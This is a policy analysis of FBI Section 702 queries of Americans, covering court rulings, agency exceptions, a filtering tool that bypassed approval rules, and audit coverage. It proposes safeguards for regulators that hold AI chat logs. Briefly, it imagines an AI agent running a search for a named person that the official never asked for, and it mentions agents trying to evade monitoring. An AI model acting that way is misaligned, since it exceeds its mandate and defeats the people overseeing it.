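| Year | FBI queries about U.S. persons | Main changes to the rules that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Agents must opt in to Section 702 data; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
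| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials or lawyers approve sensitive queries |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Agents write the reason first; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA requires approval for every query about a U.S. person |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The government originally put the 2021 total at about 3.4 million. The FBI has since removed duplicates, so five searches by an agent for the same name now count as one query instead of five. This lowers the 2021 figure by about an eighth. Klein told senators that queries had fallen from "nearly 4 million" in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, but his 2021 figure is too high by either method.

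The year 2021 is a poor baseline for other reasons. Most of the increase over 2020 came from a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to get into American infrastructure. Until that summer, the count also included accidental queries caused by the old default setting. When the FBI changed the setting, queries fell so sharply that the FISC saw no other apparent explanation for the drop. Much of the 96% fall between 2021 and 2022 may therefore have had little to do with agents becoming more careful.

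The figures from 2022 onwards are easier to compare, although they leave out searches with filtering tools that the FBI didn't record as queries.

### The inspector general's finding

In October 2025 the inspector general reported that the FBI no longer seemed to be conducting widespread improper queries about U.S. persons. NSD had reviewed about 9,089 U.S. person queries (including duplicates) from the year after RISAA and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the three-part standard, including 37 where the agent had mistyped the search term. The agent lacked enough facts to justify the query in only 18 cases. Most of the other violations were queries made without the required approval.

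The share of reviewed queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year after RISAA. The drop in the number of queries probably protected more people than this improvement did, because queries fell more than 500-fold between 2021 and 2024, while the error rate fell roughly twelvefold.

The inspector general's staff relied on NSD's judgements of individual queries and didn't make their own. They covered only one year and declined to conclude that the problem was entirely in the past. This caution seems right, since some of the FBI's worst violations came in 2020 and 2021, after earlier reforms in 2019.

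### The Hasbajrami case

Only one American court has held that a query about a U.S. person generally requires a warrant. The case began in September 2011, when federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. While he was serving it, the government disclosed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but refused to suppress the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

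The Second Circuit decided the appeal in *United States of America v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019). The judges held that the government could collect Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets without a warrant. But they treated a later query as a separate Fourth Amendment event that had to be reasonable in its own right. They sent the case back to the trial court to find out what queries the government had run and whether those queries were lawful.

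In *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (January 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled that lawfully collecting Hasbajrami's emails didn't entitle the government to search them later for whatever it wanted. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, the government could build up a store of Americans' messages and search them at will. The judge relied heavily on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it.

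The government argued that an exception for foreign intelligence applied. The judge said this exception applies only if the search serves a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would be likely to frustrate that purpose. The queries met the first condition but not the second, because they had taken place over many months and the government never explained how getting a warrant would have hindered them. In an emergency, FISA lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days.

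The judge also noted that a live message may disappear if nobody collects it in time, while a message in a government database will still be there later. This is probably the strongest part of the opinion, because it explains why a court could allow warrantless collection but not warrantless queries.

Hasbajrami gained nothing from winning this argument. The judge let the prosecution keep the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011 and couldn't have known that they needed a warrant. According to the ACLU (2026), which joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in filing a brief supporting him, the Second Circuit heard his second appeal on 28 April 2026. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

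Lawfare points out that no other court has ruled the way the New York court did. The FISC held in 2024 that querying without a warrant was consistent with the Fourth Amendment, and an Oregon court had earlier held that a query isn't a separate search. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that if the Second Circuit upholds the New York decision, agents could follow the FISC's rules and still have a New York court exclude what they found. The same analysis suggests that without Section 702 the government would probably need individual court orders for these queries anyway. The lapse could therefore give the reformers much of what they want, unless Congress restores the law without a warrant requirement.

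### Should a judge approve queries?

In 2024, an amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. Like S. 3893, two other bills in the current Congress, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901, would require a warrant for access to U.S. persons' information.

Opponents of a warrant requirement say that going to court would be too slow, but the FBI's own procedures can also be slow. Witnesses told the inspector general that requests for the deputy director's approval sometimes stayed pending for weeks or months, and some thought that was appropriate for such sensitive searches. A warrant law could also include an exception for emergencies.

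A better objection is that a warrant requires probable cause, which agents often lack in the early investigations Klein worries about. Suppose the FBI gets a tip that a man in Ohio is talking about an attack. A query could show that he has been writing to an Islamic State recruiter, but without the query, agents may never have enough evidence to get the warrant. An emergency exception that still requires probable cause wouldn't solve this.

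Congress could address this by having a judge apply the existing standard, which requires only that a query be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The agent with the tip might meet it, but the agent with a list of 19,000 donors would not. This would be a weaker check than the warrant civil liberties groups want, but it would take the decision away from the FBI.

The workload also depends on what the judge has to approve. According to an FBI letter obtained by Nextgov/FCW, 28% of the queries in 2025 returned Section 702 data. If agents could run queries freely but needed a court order to open the results, the court would have had about 2,100 applications that year, or eight per working day. This would be a large increase for a court that now deals with a few hundred individual targets a year, but it might be manageable with more judges.

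Some critics of the New York decision think it requires too little of the government. They argue that because the decision treats these queries as serving national security, the government could avoid the warrant requirement just by giving better reasons for urgency. The government gave no reasons in Hasbajrami's case, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test would be.

### What the queries find

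The best public example in favour of queries is a plot the FBI disclosed in 2024. As Klein describes it, a query about a U.S. person revealed a link to a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had already acquired the means for an attack and picked targets, and the FBI stopped the plot within weeks. Klein also points to the 2009 Fort Hood shooting. The government held emails between the gunman and the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, and a commission later criticised investigators for not searching the database to see whether al-Awlaki had replied.

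These cases show that searching existing records can matter a great deal, but they provide much less evidence about whether a judge would have refused permission. The public also cannot check what else the FBI knew about the 2024 suspect, because the government chose which details to release.

Klein adds that many of the Americans concerned are victims of hacking or espionage, whom the FBI wants to warn. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* lists 786 victim queries and 3,934 queries about the subjects of investigations, apparently for 2025. Victim queries would then be about 11% of the total. Some victim queries may be very valuable, but they are a weak reason for leaving the other 89% without a court order. The FBI could also ask many victims for consent, since an agent who searches for a victim's email address already has a way to contact them, though the FBI might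 not want to do so if the hackers could be reading the victim's mail.

Critics have much more evidence that queries are misused than that they are useless, but the hit rates give some support to the second claim. In 2024, 38% of the FBI's queries, or about 2,100, returned Section 702 data. In 2025 the FBI ran almost 1,900 more queries and got about the same number of hits. A search that finds nothing can still help to rule someone out, but these numbers make it harder to argue that more queries automatically produce more intelligence.

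The steep fall in queries since 2021 could have been a useful test of their value. If the queries were essential, one might expect the FBI to have missed some threats as a result. FBI and NSD witnesses told the inspector general that they worried about this, but neither agency had analysed why queries had fallen. No public example seems to have emerged of an attack that the missing queries would have prevented. This is fairly weak evidence that the queries were not essential, because a connection may go unnoticed if no agent looks for it.

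### Searching AI logs for something else

Suppose a safety regulator has obtained 5,000 chats to test a model's pathogen filter. One user mentions that her visa has expired, another describes buying pills from a neighbour, and a third is drafting a speech against the government. These details are irrelevant to the test, but an immigration agency could ask the regulator to search the chats for expired visas, the police might want to search them for drug purchases, and a vindictive official might want to find critics of the government.

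The FBI's record makes this a realistic worry. The government collected the Section 702 data to monitor foreigners, but agents also searched it for information about protesters and political donors. Chat logs could be more tempting to search, because people tell chatbots things about themselves that they wouldn't put in an email to a company.

AI also makes such searches easier. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications, which fits a search for a name or phone number. A regulator could instead have a language model read every chat and list the users who seem to be in the country illegally, without entering anybody's name. Under a log-access law, any process that picks out people or conversations, including filters and classifiers, should count as a query.

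**A purpose limit** would allow the regulator to search chats only for reasons listed in the law, such as testing a safeguard or checking a developer's claim. The list needs to be specific, because a term as broad as "AI safety" could let an official describe a search for users with extreme political views as research into misuse. RISAA has a similar gap. It bans only queries whose sole purpose is to find evidence of a crime, so an agent who also wants foreign intelligence can still run the search. A purpose limit also depends on people describing their motives honestly, and the FISC had good reason to doubt the FBI's report of zero crime-only queries.

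**A bar on sharing** would stop the regulator from passing users' chats to the police or immigration officials, whatever it found in them. It would need an exception for imminent threats to life, and it shouldn't stop prosecutors from getting evidence that a company lied to the regulator. The police would lose little, because they can already use a warrant to get a suspect's chats from the developer. The bar would deny them only chats that the developer has deleted and the regulator has kept. The regulator should therefore delete chats once it has finished the test. A later government could repeal the bar, just as the 2025 minimisation procedures changed the rules for Section 702 data collected since 2008, but it couldn't recover deleted chats.

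A warrant would be most useful when the regulator itself wants to identify someone, such as a user who received working instructions for a pathogen. A judge could then ask what the regulator already knows and whether it needs the person's name. Routine tests of the model wouldn't need a warrant at this stage, because they don't require searching for a particular person.

It would be unwise to leave the warrant question to the courts. The New York decision suggests that a safety purpose wouldn't justify searching the records later for evidence of crimes. The Second Circuit also distinguished between an agency searching its own files and one searching a much larger database that another agency built for other reasons. Police searching a regulator's chats would be doing roughly the second. In 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that a geofence warrant for location history involves a Fourth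 Amendment search (Dreeben 2026, *Unpacking the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision*). That makes it harder to argue that people lose their rights over data just because a company holds it. But none of these cases concerned a safety regulator or a chatbot.

The design of the database may matter as much as the legal rule. The FBI's change to a default setting in 2021 seems to have prevented more accidental queries than years of training did. A regulator could go further by leaving names and account numbers with the developer and giving its staff no tool for searching by person. That would make it much harder for an official to find a particular critic of the government.

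Most of these restrictions would be unnecessary for test scores and training records, because the purpose of having access is to search them freely for signs of trouble. Agent transcripts need some care because they contain employees' instructions. An official should be able to search all the transcripts for attempts to evade monitoring, but not to find out which engineer has been talking to a journalist.

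## Exceptions to the rules, and who granted them

Congress wrote some of Section 702's exceptions into the statute, and the FISC approved others when it reviewed the agencies' procedures. The agencies granted themselves the rest by deciding that a rule didn't cover what they were doing. These exceptions are the most worrying, because nobody outside the executive branch had to agree to them first.

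### Exceptions in the statute

Emergency exceptions to prior approval, such as RISAA's exception for threats of death or serious injury, seem to get little use. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, the FBI ran about 230 batch jobs with a lawyer's approval from March 2022 to November 2024, and three without it in emergencies.

The exceptions to RISAA's ban on crime-only queries are used much more often. One covers threats to life, and the other covers litigation. Prosecutors have to give defendants certain evidence the government holds, and they may need to search the Section 702 database to find it. Such a search can therefore help the person it is about. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Justice Department lawyers clear these searches in advance, although no statute or policy requires them to.

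PCLOB's staff report of April 2026 counts 1,081 crime-only queries about U.S. persons in the year to November 2025, up from 114 the year before. The FBI told the board that it had more evidence to disclose in criminal cases in 2025. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figure includes repeated searches and the FISC's opinion gives 348 crime-only queries for September to November 2024 alone. If all 1,081 were separate searches, they would make up about 15% of the FBI's queries about U.S. persons that year, a large share for an exception the court called "narrow".

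### The court order that the FBI never sought

From 2018 until the ban in 2024, the FBI could search for evidence of ordinary crimes, but it sometimes needed an order from the FISC to read what it found. An agent needed the order only if all of these were true:

- The search was about a U.S. person.
- Its only purpose was to find evidence of a crime.
- It was part of a predicated criminal investigation, meaning one that the FBI had opened on the basis of facts.
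- That investigation had nothing to do with national security.

Suppose an agent had opened a tax-fraud investigation into the freight broker in Houston. The agent needed a court order to read her emails, unless the agent wrote that the search might also turn up something about missile parts. The agent also didn't need an order if they were only checking a tip and hadn't opened a full investigation yet. This second exception is backwards, because an agent at that stage would have less evidence against her.

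PCLOB reports that the FBI hadn't applied for a single order by September 2023. Perhaps very few searches met all four conditions. But agents themselves described the purpose of each search, and a judge could review only the searches they had labelled as needing an order, so the lack of applications is weak evidence about how often agents were looking for ordinary crimes.

### Exceptions that the court approved

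The FBI's court-approved procedures contain a second emergency exception, for queries about politicians, journalists and religious groups. It covers cyber attacks and attacks on infrastructure as well as threats to life. It seems odd that the most sensitive queries have the looser exception.

Other exceptions let agencies keep data they would normally have to destroy. The FBI must generally delete unreviewed raw messages within five years of the expiry of the certification under which it collected them. But if a lawsuit requires the messages as evidence, the agencies can keep them until it ends. This exception is hard to avoid, since a defendant might need the messages. The FISC makes the agencies send it a yearly list of every such lawsuit and the data they are keeping for it. After the FBI purged the 72 million items it had kept by mistake, it still held 380, either because of lawsuits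 or because it was still recalling reports based on them.

A senior official can also extend the five-year limit by deciding in writing that the information serves a foreign intelligence need, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains. The agencies can depart from their minimisation and querying rules to answer a demand from Congress, provided they promptly identify the demand to the court.

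The best-documented exception of this kind covers foreigners who apply to come to the United States. The NSA can search Section 702 data for their links to terrorism or drug trafficking without first having a reason to expect any. The government proposed this in October 2021, and the FISC approved it in April 2023 after considering whether it complied with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. According to *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, an amicus warned the court that the searches could expose Americans' identities. The procedures now limit what the NSA can pass on about Americans it finds this way, and as of January 2025 it had passed on nothing under that provision.

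The government had to describe the exception and defend it before a judge, which led to specific limits. This took eighteen months, a long wait, though the NSA could still vet travellers' names by other means in the meantime. The post suggests that the limits may go too far, since they could stop border officials from learning that a traveller knows an American drug smuggler, and that may be right.

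Court approval of a rule doesn't determine how staff will understand it. In 2025 the CIA removed from its procedures several examples of information it may keep indefinitely. The government told the court that it would put appropriate examples in policy documents and training instead. The judge had no objection, but those documents aren't part of the text that the court approves.

### Exceptions that agencies gave themselves

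Agencies don't always interpret their rules in their own favor. RISAA's ban on crime-only queries is ambiguous and might cover only searches about U.S. persons, but the FBI also applies it to searches about foreigners. NSD and ODNI, however, chose a reading that favored the NSA when they concluded that its searches for targets chosen under Executive Order 12333 had always complied with the rules, although the FISC doubted the explanation.

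Software sometimes creates an exception that nobody decided to grant. One FBI system automatically marked items as "empty" to help staff manage their work, though some contained email headers or chats. The deletion software treated any marked item as reviewed, so it could keep the item for longer than the rules allowed. The FBI switched the marking off in October 2024 but can't tell how much it wrongly kept. The FISC thought the harm was small, which seems fair for emails that were mostly blank.

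The FBI's filtering tool was more serious. Suppose an FBI analyst searches for the email address of the shipping agent in Dubai, which doesn't require a lawyer's approval because the shipping agent is a foreigner. The search returns 3,000 emails. The analyst opens a drop-down menu that lists everyone who has exchanged messages with the shipping agent and how many times each person appears in the results. The broker in Houston appears 212 times. The analyst clicks on her name and reads her messages.

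If the analyst had typed the broker's address into the main search box and marked it correctly, the system would have required a written reason and the details of a lawyer's approval. The menu required neither. It also showed the analyst whom to look for, so the analyst didn't need to have heard of the broker.

The FBI treated sorting, some kinds of filtering and searching within results as things a user does after a query has finished, so it didn't count the click as a query. This was a natural view in 2014, when the FBI introduced the tool, because Congress didn't define a query until 2018 and most of the rules on written reasons and prior approval followed between 2021 and 2024. The FBI could have checked whether the menu ran queries each time the rules changed, but apparently nobody did, or nobody acted on the answer.

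By the summer of 2024, the tool bypassed most of the protections for Americans. An analyst could use it to pick out a U.S. person without a lawyer's approval, a written reason or a record of the search term. The tool didn't require the deputy director's approval even if the person was a senator, and it had no prompt to stop an analyst who wanted only evidence of a crime. The Justice Department had no records to audit because the system recorded no query.

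### How the Justice Department found out

NSD's lawyers don't have access to the FBI's main search system. They sometimes see FBI staff use it during visits to field offices, and on one of these visits, in August 2024, they noticed the filter. NSD promptly told the FISC, which ordered further reports.

On 7 February 2025 NSD told the court it had concluded that choosing a person from the list ran a new search of the raw data, using that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting or hiding results. NSD told the FBI to turn the tool off, and the FBI did so that month. NSD couldn't check whether past uses had followed the rules, because the system hadn't been set up to record them.

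The judge didn't independently rule on the tool in the March 2025 opinion, though some accounts treat it as a ruling against the tool. The opinion records NSD's finding, the tool's shutdown and the FBI's promise to explain itself to the court if it turned the tool back on. The judge then approved the FBI's procedures along with the other agencies'.

Later in 2025 the FBI rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a query and brings up the usual prompts. NSD was satisfied, the FBI reactivated the filter, and NSD informed the court at around the same time.

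### Did the tool only narrow lawful results?

PCLOB accepts that the filter ran queries but thinks the risks to privacy were probably "minimal". Except in rare cases, the filter showed an analyst only messages that the first search had already returned. NSD reasoned similarly that if the first search was proper, most of the filtered searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the basic standard too. It found no sign that anyone had used the tool to look for politicians or for evidence of ordinary crimes. (The board had only one member at the time, and it needs three to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.)

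The argument works well when the first search returns few emails. If it returns 40, the analyst can find the broker's by scrolling, so it would be silly to require a lawyer's approval to read the emails out of order.

But that argument would apply to every query, because every query returns part of a collection that the FBI already holds lawfully. If narrowing lawful data down to one American were harmless, no query about an American would need approval. The approval rules treat picking her out as a separate intrusion, even though the government already has her emails.

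When the first search returns 40,000 emails, the menu lets the analyst do something they couldn't realistically do by scrolling. Nobody knows whether large or small first searches were more typical, because the FBI didn't record how people used the tool. For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that NSD found no evidence of the worst uses. Goitein told senators that the number of these searches remains unknown.

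The filter is best seen as an old feature that became an exception as Congress and the FBI tightened the rules around it. Most of those rules didn't exist when the FBI built the filter, and there is no evidence that it was built to evade them. The exception arose from later changes to the rules, so the same thing could easily happen to a more careful agency.

### What the 2026 opinion reportedly says

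The FISC addressed filtering tools again on 17 March 2026. Its opinion was still secret in late October, when Laperruque (2026) criticised the delay in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Everything public about the court's reasoning comes from anonymous sources, government talking points and news reports, so the details may be wrong.

A person familiar with the ruling told Nextgov/FCW that the judge had raised concerns about filters at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. According to The American Prospect (2026), The New York Times reported that the agencies must redesign the filters. The Times said that when an analyst searches for a foreign target and then narrows the results to an American, the search in effect becomes a query about that American. WIRED reported, according to VPNLab's summary in *Senators* (2026), that the filters let analysts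 extract Americans' messages without the approvals, reasons or records that the law requires.

If the Times is right, the court has gone further than NSD did in 2025. NSD's conclusion depended on the software running a new search after the click. An engineer could get around that by writing a filter that only hides everyone else's messages, and neither the broker nor the analyst would notice a difference. A rule based on the effect of narrowing would cover both versions.

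The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes from the news reports that the FBI kept using a second, similar tool after shutting down the first, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had tools like it. The government's talking points say more mildly that the court found the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies".

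The phrase "proposed approach" suggests that the government had asked the court to accept the tools. If it asked before using them, the court was only refusing to grant an exception. If analysts were already using them, as most of the reporting implies, the agencies had granted themselves another exception. That would be harder to excuse than the original filter, because NSD had by then explained the problem.

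### When a language model reads everything

The agencies did ask the FISC about some kinds of machine analysis. In 2023 the court let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a query, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. Processing includes steps that a machine takes to identify, label or organise messages. The exclusion doesn't apply if the machine shows information to a person, or uses it for an investigation without anyone looking at it. In 2024 the court also accepted a CIA tool that analyses messages as they arrive but returns nothing until an analyst runs a query.

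The exception for processing came from the agency and the court, not the statute. The note argues that the tools probably resemble search engines built on language models, although the government has redacted the details. It defends the court's approach with a test of "human observability," under which a machine's work needs closer legal scrutiny once it makes private information visible to someone.

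Suppose a regulator holds 5,000 chats, and an official uses a language model to find users who have criticised the health minister. The model processes every chat and identifies one woman, who complained about "that idiot in charge of the hospitals". It is unclear whether this counts as a search for her, even though the official never entered her name.

If an official finds a user in the logs without entering her name, this is arguably not a search for her under FISA's wording, even though the official learns her name and everything a search by name would have revealed. Just Security raises the same problem with Section 702 data, where a model that matches on meaning can find a protest organiser who never writes the word "protest".

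The model also should not be treated as having searched for all 5,000 users just because it read all their chats. Otherwise, every routine test of a pathogen filter would count as thousands of searches for people, and officials would need approval so often that it would become a formality.

The table compares three possible definitions of a search for a person.

| What an official does | Someone enters the person's name or account | Someone sees or uses what a chat contains | The result singles out a person |
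|---|---|---|---|
| Types a user's name into a search box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks on one user in a list of results | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Asks who criticised the minister, and the model names a user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads 50 random chats with the names removed | No | Yes | No |
| Has a model label every chat by topic, without looking at any | No | No | No |

The definition in the last column looks best for deciding when an official needs approval. It would cover both the menu and the question about the minister, but not routine testing. The wider definition in the middle column would suit record-keeping, since a regulator can easily log every chat that its staff open. If a law used only the first definition, an official could repeatedly find critics of the minister without needing approval, and an auditor who later checked for searches for people would find none.

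An official can't ask in advance for approval to look for a woman whose name they don't know yet. The software could first return only a number, such as "one user matches", and the official would have to give a judge a reason before seeing who it is. The criminal-query order of 2018 also sensibly required a judge's approval after the search but before the agent read the messages. It failed partly because the requirement depended on how the agent described the search. Under a log-access law, the requirement should depend on what the result would reveal, whatever purpose the official gives.

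Officials can also identify people from counts alone. An official who asks how many critics of the minister are nurses, then how many of those live in Leeds, may soon narrow the group to one person without opening a chat. The software should therefore refuse to report very small counts without approval, and record every question so that an auditor can spot a series like this.

An AI agent might find the woman's name while answering the official's general question, then search for her account to give a fuller answer, even though the official never asked for that second search. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the FISC reasoned that it makes no difference whether a person or an algorithm inspects the information a search retrieves. A log-access law should make this explicit, and the agent's software should stop before it searches for anyone by name.

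Language models could also weaken limits on how long a regulator keeps chats. If an official can extend the limit by signing a written reason, a model could draft 5,000 plausible reasons in an afternoon, and the official probably wouldn't read them all. Just Security makes this argument about the five-year limit under Section 702. A regulator should have to ask a judge for any extension and explain which unfinished test or lawsuit requires those particular chats.

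No definition will cover every new feature, so the law also needs a default. Any new way of finding people or narrowing results should count as a search for a person until the court agrees that it doesn't. The regulator's engineers would sometimes have to wait for permission to add a harmless sorting button, but the FBI had the opposite default and used its menu for more than ten years before anyone told the court.

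## How compliance was audited

NSD's lawyers found the FBI's filtering tool by watching someone use it. Most of their audit work was less direct, and they read lists of searches that the FBI had sent them.

Critics sometimes call the audits of Section 702 cursory, a criticism that is fairer for some audits and years than for others. The table sets out the main reviewers of targeting and FBI queries, based largely on descriptions from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

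| Reviewer | What it checked | How much of it | What it saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA staff | New selectors | Every one, before collection | Whether the entry contained the necessary citations |
| NSD, with ODNI | NSA targeting | Every decision, afterwards | The analyst's written reasons, and the cited sources on request |
| NSD, with ODNI, before RISAA | FBI queries | Samples, usually from 20 to 30 field offices | FBI logs and agents' answers to questions |
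| NSD, since RISAA | FBI queries | Every query marked as being about a U.S. person, and samples of the rest | FBI logs, written reasons and agents' answers |
| FBI's Office of Internal Auditing | FBI queries | Samples at first; since RISAA, the same U.S. person queries as NSD | Logs, approval forms and some case records |
| Justice Department's inspector general | The FBI's use of Section 702 | Two reviews, in 2012 and 2025 | For the 2025 review: documents, 26 interviews and NSD's findings |
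| PCLOB | The whole programme | Three reports, in 2014, 2023 and 2026 | For the 2026 report: briefings, documents and letters from the agencies |

### Targeting

The charge is weakest for targeting, where NSD's lawyers reviewed every NSA decision. They relied on the analyst's explanation and could ask for the reports it cited. Twice a year, NSD and ODNI sent a joint assessment to the FISC and Congress. RISAA's new audit duty covered only FBI queries, so it didn't change this arrangement.

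PCLOB reports compliance rates of at least 99.82% for the NSA's targeting and 99.96% for the FBI's between June 2021 and November 2024. To get these rates, the government divides the number of incidents in a six-month period by the average number of selectors under collection, then subtracts the result from 100%. If that average were 350,000, a rate of 99.82% would mean about 630 incidents in six months.

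PCLOB's staff conclude that the agencies are overwhelmingly not targeting Americans, "even inadvertently or mistakenly". This is probably true, but the incident rate is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The rate includes only incidents that someone noticed. Targeting an American in Dubai whom an analyst reasonably presumed to be foreign wouldn't count as an incident until the NSA learned that the person was American. The rate also includes late reports and documentation errors, so many of the incidents don't involve a wrong target. It mostly measures whether analysts followed the procedures, and it is reassuring on that point.

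### Queries before RISAA

The critics have a better case on audit coverage. Each year NSD and ODNI chose some of the FBI's field offices and generally read about 90 days of their queries. They gave priority to large offices with many FISA investigations, so some small offices waited four years between audits. At 90 days every four years, the auditors would have seen about 6% of such an office's queries.

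Until 2019, FBI agents didn't have to record why they had searched for an American, and the FISC found in 2018 that this limited what NSD could check. The pandemic then reduced NSD's visits to field offices. In 2023 the court thought the FBI was improving, but noted that NSD had examined only a fraction of the queries and could have missed serious violations.

The FBI and its auditors at the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) also disagreed about the rules. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), from a privacy group that opposes warrantless queries, summarises an inspector general's audit of how the two worked together. NSD thought the FBI searched too broadly, while the FBI kept arguing, unsuccessfully, that it should be able to search for potential informants it had no reason to suspect of anything.

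They also disagreed about which facts were "material" enough to report to the FISC. The FBI counted only facts that would change the court's decision, although the standard covered any fact capable of influencing it. EPIC notes that the dispute delayed reports of violations.

The FBI set up its own audit office in 2020. The office's first audit sampled 2,159 queries from the year to March 2021 and found that 82% met the basic standard for a query, compared with about 91% in NSD's reviews for 2021. The gap shows how much a compliance rate can depend on the sample and on who judges it, but it doesn't show that NSD was too lenient, because the two samples covered different periods and the FBI's included data from other parts of FISA.

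The FBI office's second audit covered 558 queries from July 2021 to March 2022 and found 96% compliance. NSD staff told the inspector general that the auditors had become better at applying the standard, which may explain some of the improvement.

NSD's lawyers seem to have read their samples carefully in these years, and they uncovered the search for 19,000 political donors and tens of thousands of other improper queries. But the samples were too small and often came too late.

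### Queries since RISAA

RISAA required the Justice Department to audit every query the FBI marked as being about a U.S. person within 180 days. NSD moved faster than that and began auditing each week's queries the following week. Its lawyers receive a log showing the search term, the date, the agent and the agent's written reason. If something is unclear, they email the agent or the field office's lawyer.

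The FBI's auditors review the same queries. For example, they check whether the search term matches the one on the approval form and whether the right person approved it. They can also get supporting records from the FBI's internal databases and pass them to NSD, whose lawyers can't log in to the systems that agents search.

These audits are detailed enough to catch typing errors, which made up more than a quarter of the violations in the first year and are easy to miss unless the auditor compares the terms closely. NSD also found seven searches about the news media that the FBI's own approval process had failed to stop. The agent had marked them as sensitive on the form, but the FBI lawyer who approved them forgot to say that the deputy director had to approve them too.

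A false reason would be harder to catch. Suppose an agent searches for the freight broker in Houston and falsely writes that her name appears on the paperwork for a suspicious shipment. The log contains that sentence but not the paperwork. An auditor can ask to see the paperwork, but the published reports don't show how often auditors do. NSD found that agents had too few facts in only 18 of about 9,089 queries. Agents may have become more careful about when they searched, or the low number may be partly because they had learned to write better explanations.

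PCLOB emphasises that each of these queries gets three reviews, including prior approval. The two later reviews aren't entirely independent, because NSD's lawyers read the FBI auditors' worksheet before contacting an agent to avoid repeating questions. The inspector general found that it could be hard to tell which office had identified a violation.

This is considerate to agents, but it wastes a chance to estimate how many violations both offices miss. Suppose two auditors review the same searches separately. One finds 20 violations and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second auditor found half of the 20 violations that the first one found, so the second auditor's 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about five. The estimate will be too low if some violations are hard for anyone to spot, but it is better than assuming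 that the auditors missed none.

### Searches outside the audit

An agent's own label determines whether a query gets the full audit. If the agent marks the query as about a foreigner, NSD sees it only if it falls into a sample.

NSD's samples from the year after RISAA contained 11,165 queries marked this way, and 66 of them were actually about U.S. persons. That error rate is low, about 0.6%, and one agent using outdated guidance ran 37 of the 66. But the total number of queries marked this way is unknown. If the FBI ran 100,000 of them in a year, about 600 queries about U.S. persons would escape the full audit at that rate.

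Most of these mistakes are probably innocent, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes an earlier case in which an employee mislabelled a query to read the results without writing a reason. The FBI classed this as negligence, which seems too lenient.

Agents can also avoid an audit without breaking any rule. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. Some employees reportedly find the approval forms and auditors' questions a burden, or fear being punished for a small mistake. If they respond by scrolling through a foreigner's emails until they reach an American's, the number of recorded queries falls and auditors have no query to review.

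### What 98.5% means

The government has published several compliance rates for FBI queries since RISAA. They are easy to confuse.

| Rate | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | PCLOB | U.S. person queries, April to November 2024 |
| 98.66% | PCLOB | U.S. person queries, April 2024 to April 2025 |
| 99.3% | Inspector general and PCLOB | The same year, counting only failures to meet the basic query standard |
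| 98.9% | *Section 702 by the Numbers* | U.S. person queries that NSD reviewed; no period given |

PCLOB's summary describes the first figure as covering the "first year" after RISAA, but the dates it gives span only about seven months. The second should be 98.6%, since NSD found 127 violations in about 9,089 queries. The last comes from a March 2026 government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers*. The four figures don't establish a trend, because the differences are small and all of them leave out queries the FBI didn't mark as being about a U.S. person.

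One person's errors can also change the overall rate substantially. In NSD's sample reviews for December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of FBI queries broke the rules. Without the errors of a single analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, the figure would have been 1.61%.

The bigger problem is searches that nobody recorded. The FBI recorded 7,413 queries about U.S. persons in 2025. At 98.5% compliance, about 111 of them would have broken the rules, and the other 7,302 would have been proper. (This is only a rough calculation, because the rate and the count come from different periods and treat repeated searches differently.)

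Suppose FBI staff made another 7,413 searches that no system recorded, and half of those were improper. That adds about 3,706 proper searches, for a total of 11,008 out of 14,826. True compliance would be about 74%, but the auditors would still correctly report 98.5% for the searches they saw.

| Unrecorded searches | Share of them improper | True compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.5% |
| 741 | Half | 94% |
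| 7,413 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 7,413 | Half | 74% |
| 7,413 | All | 49% |

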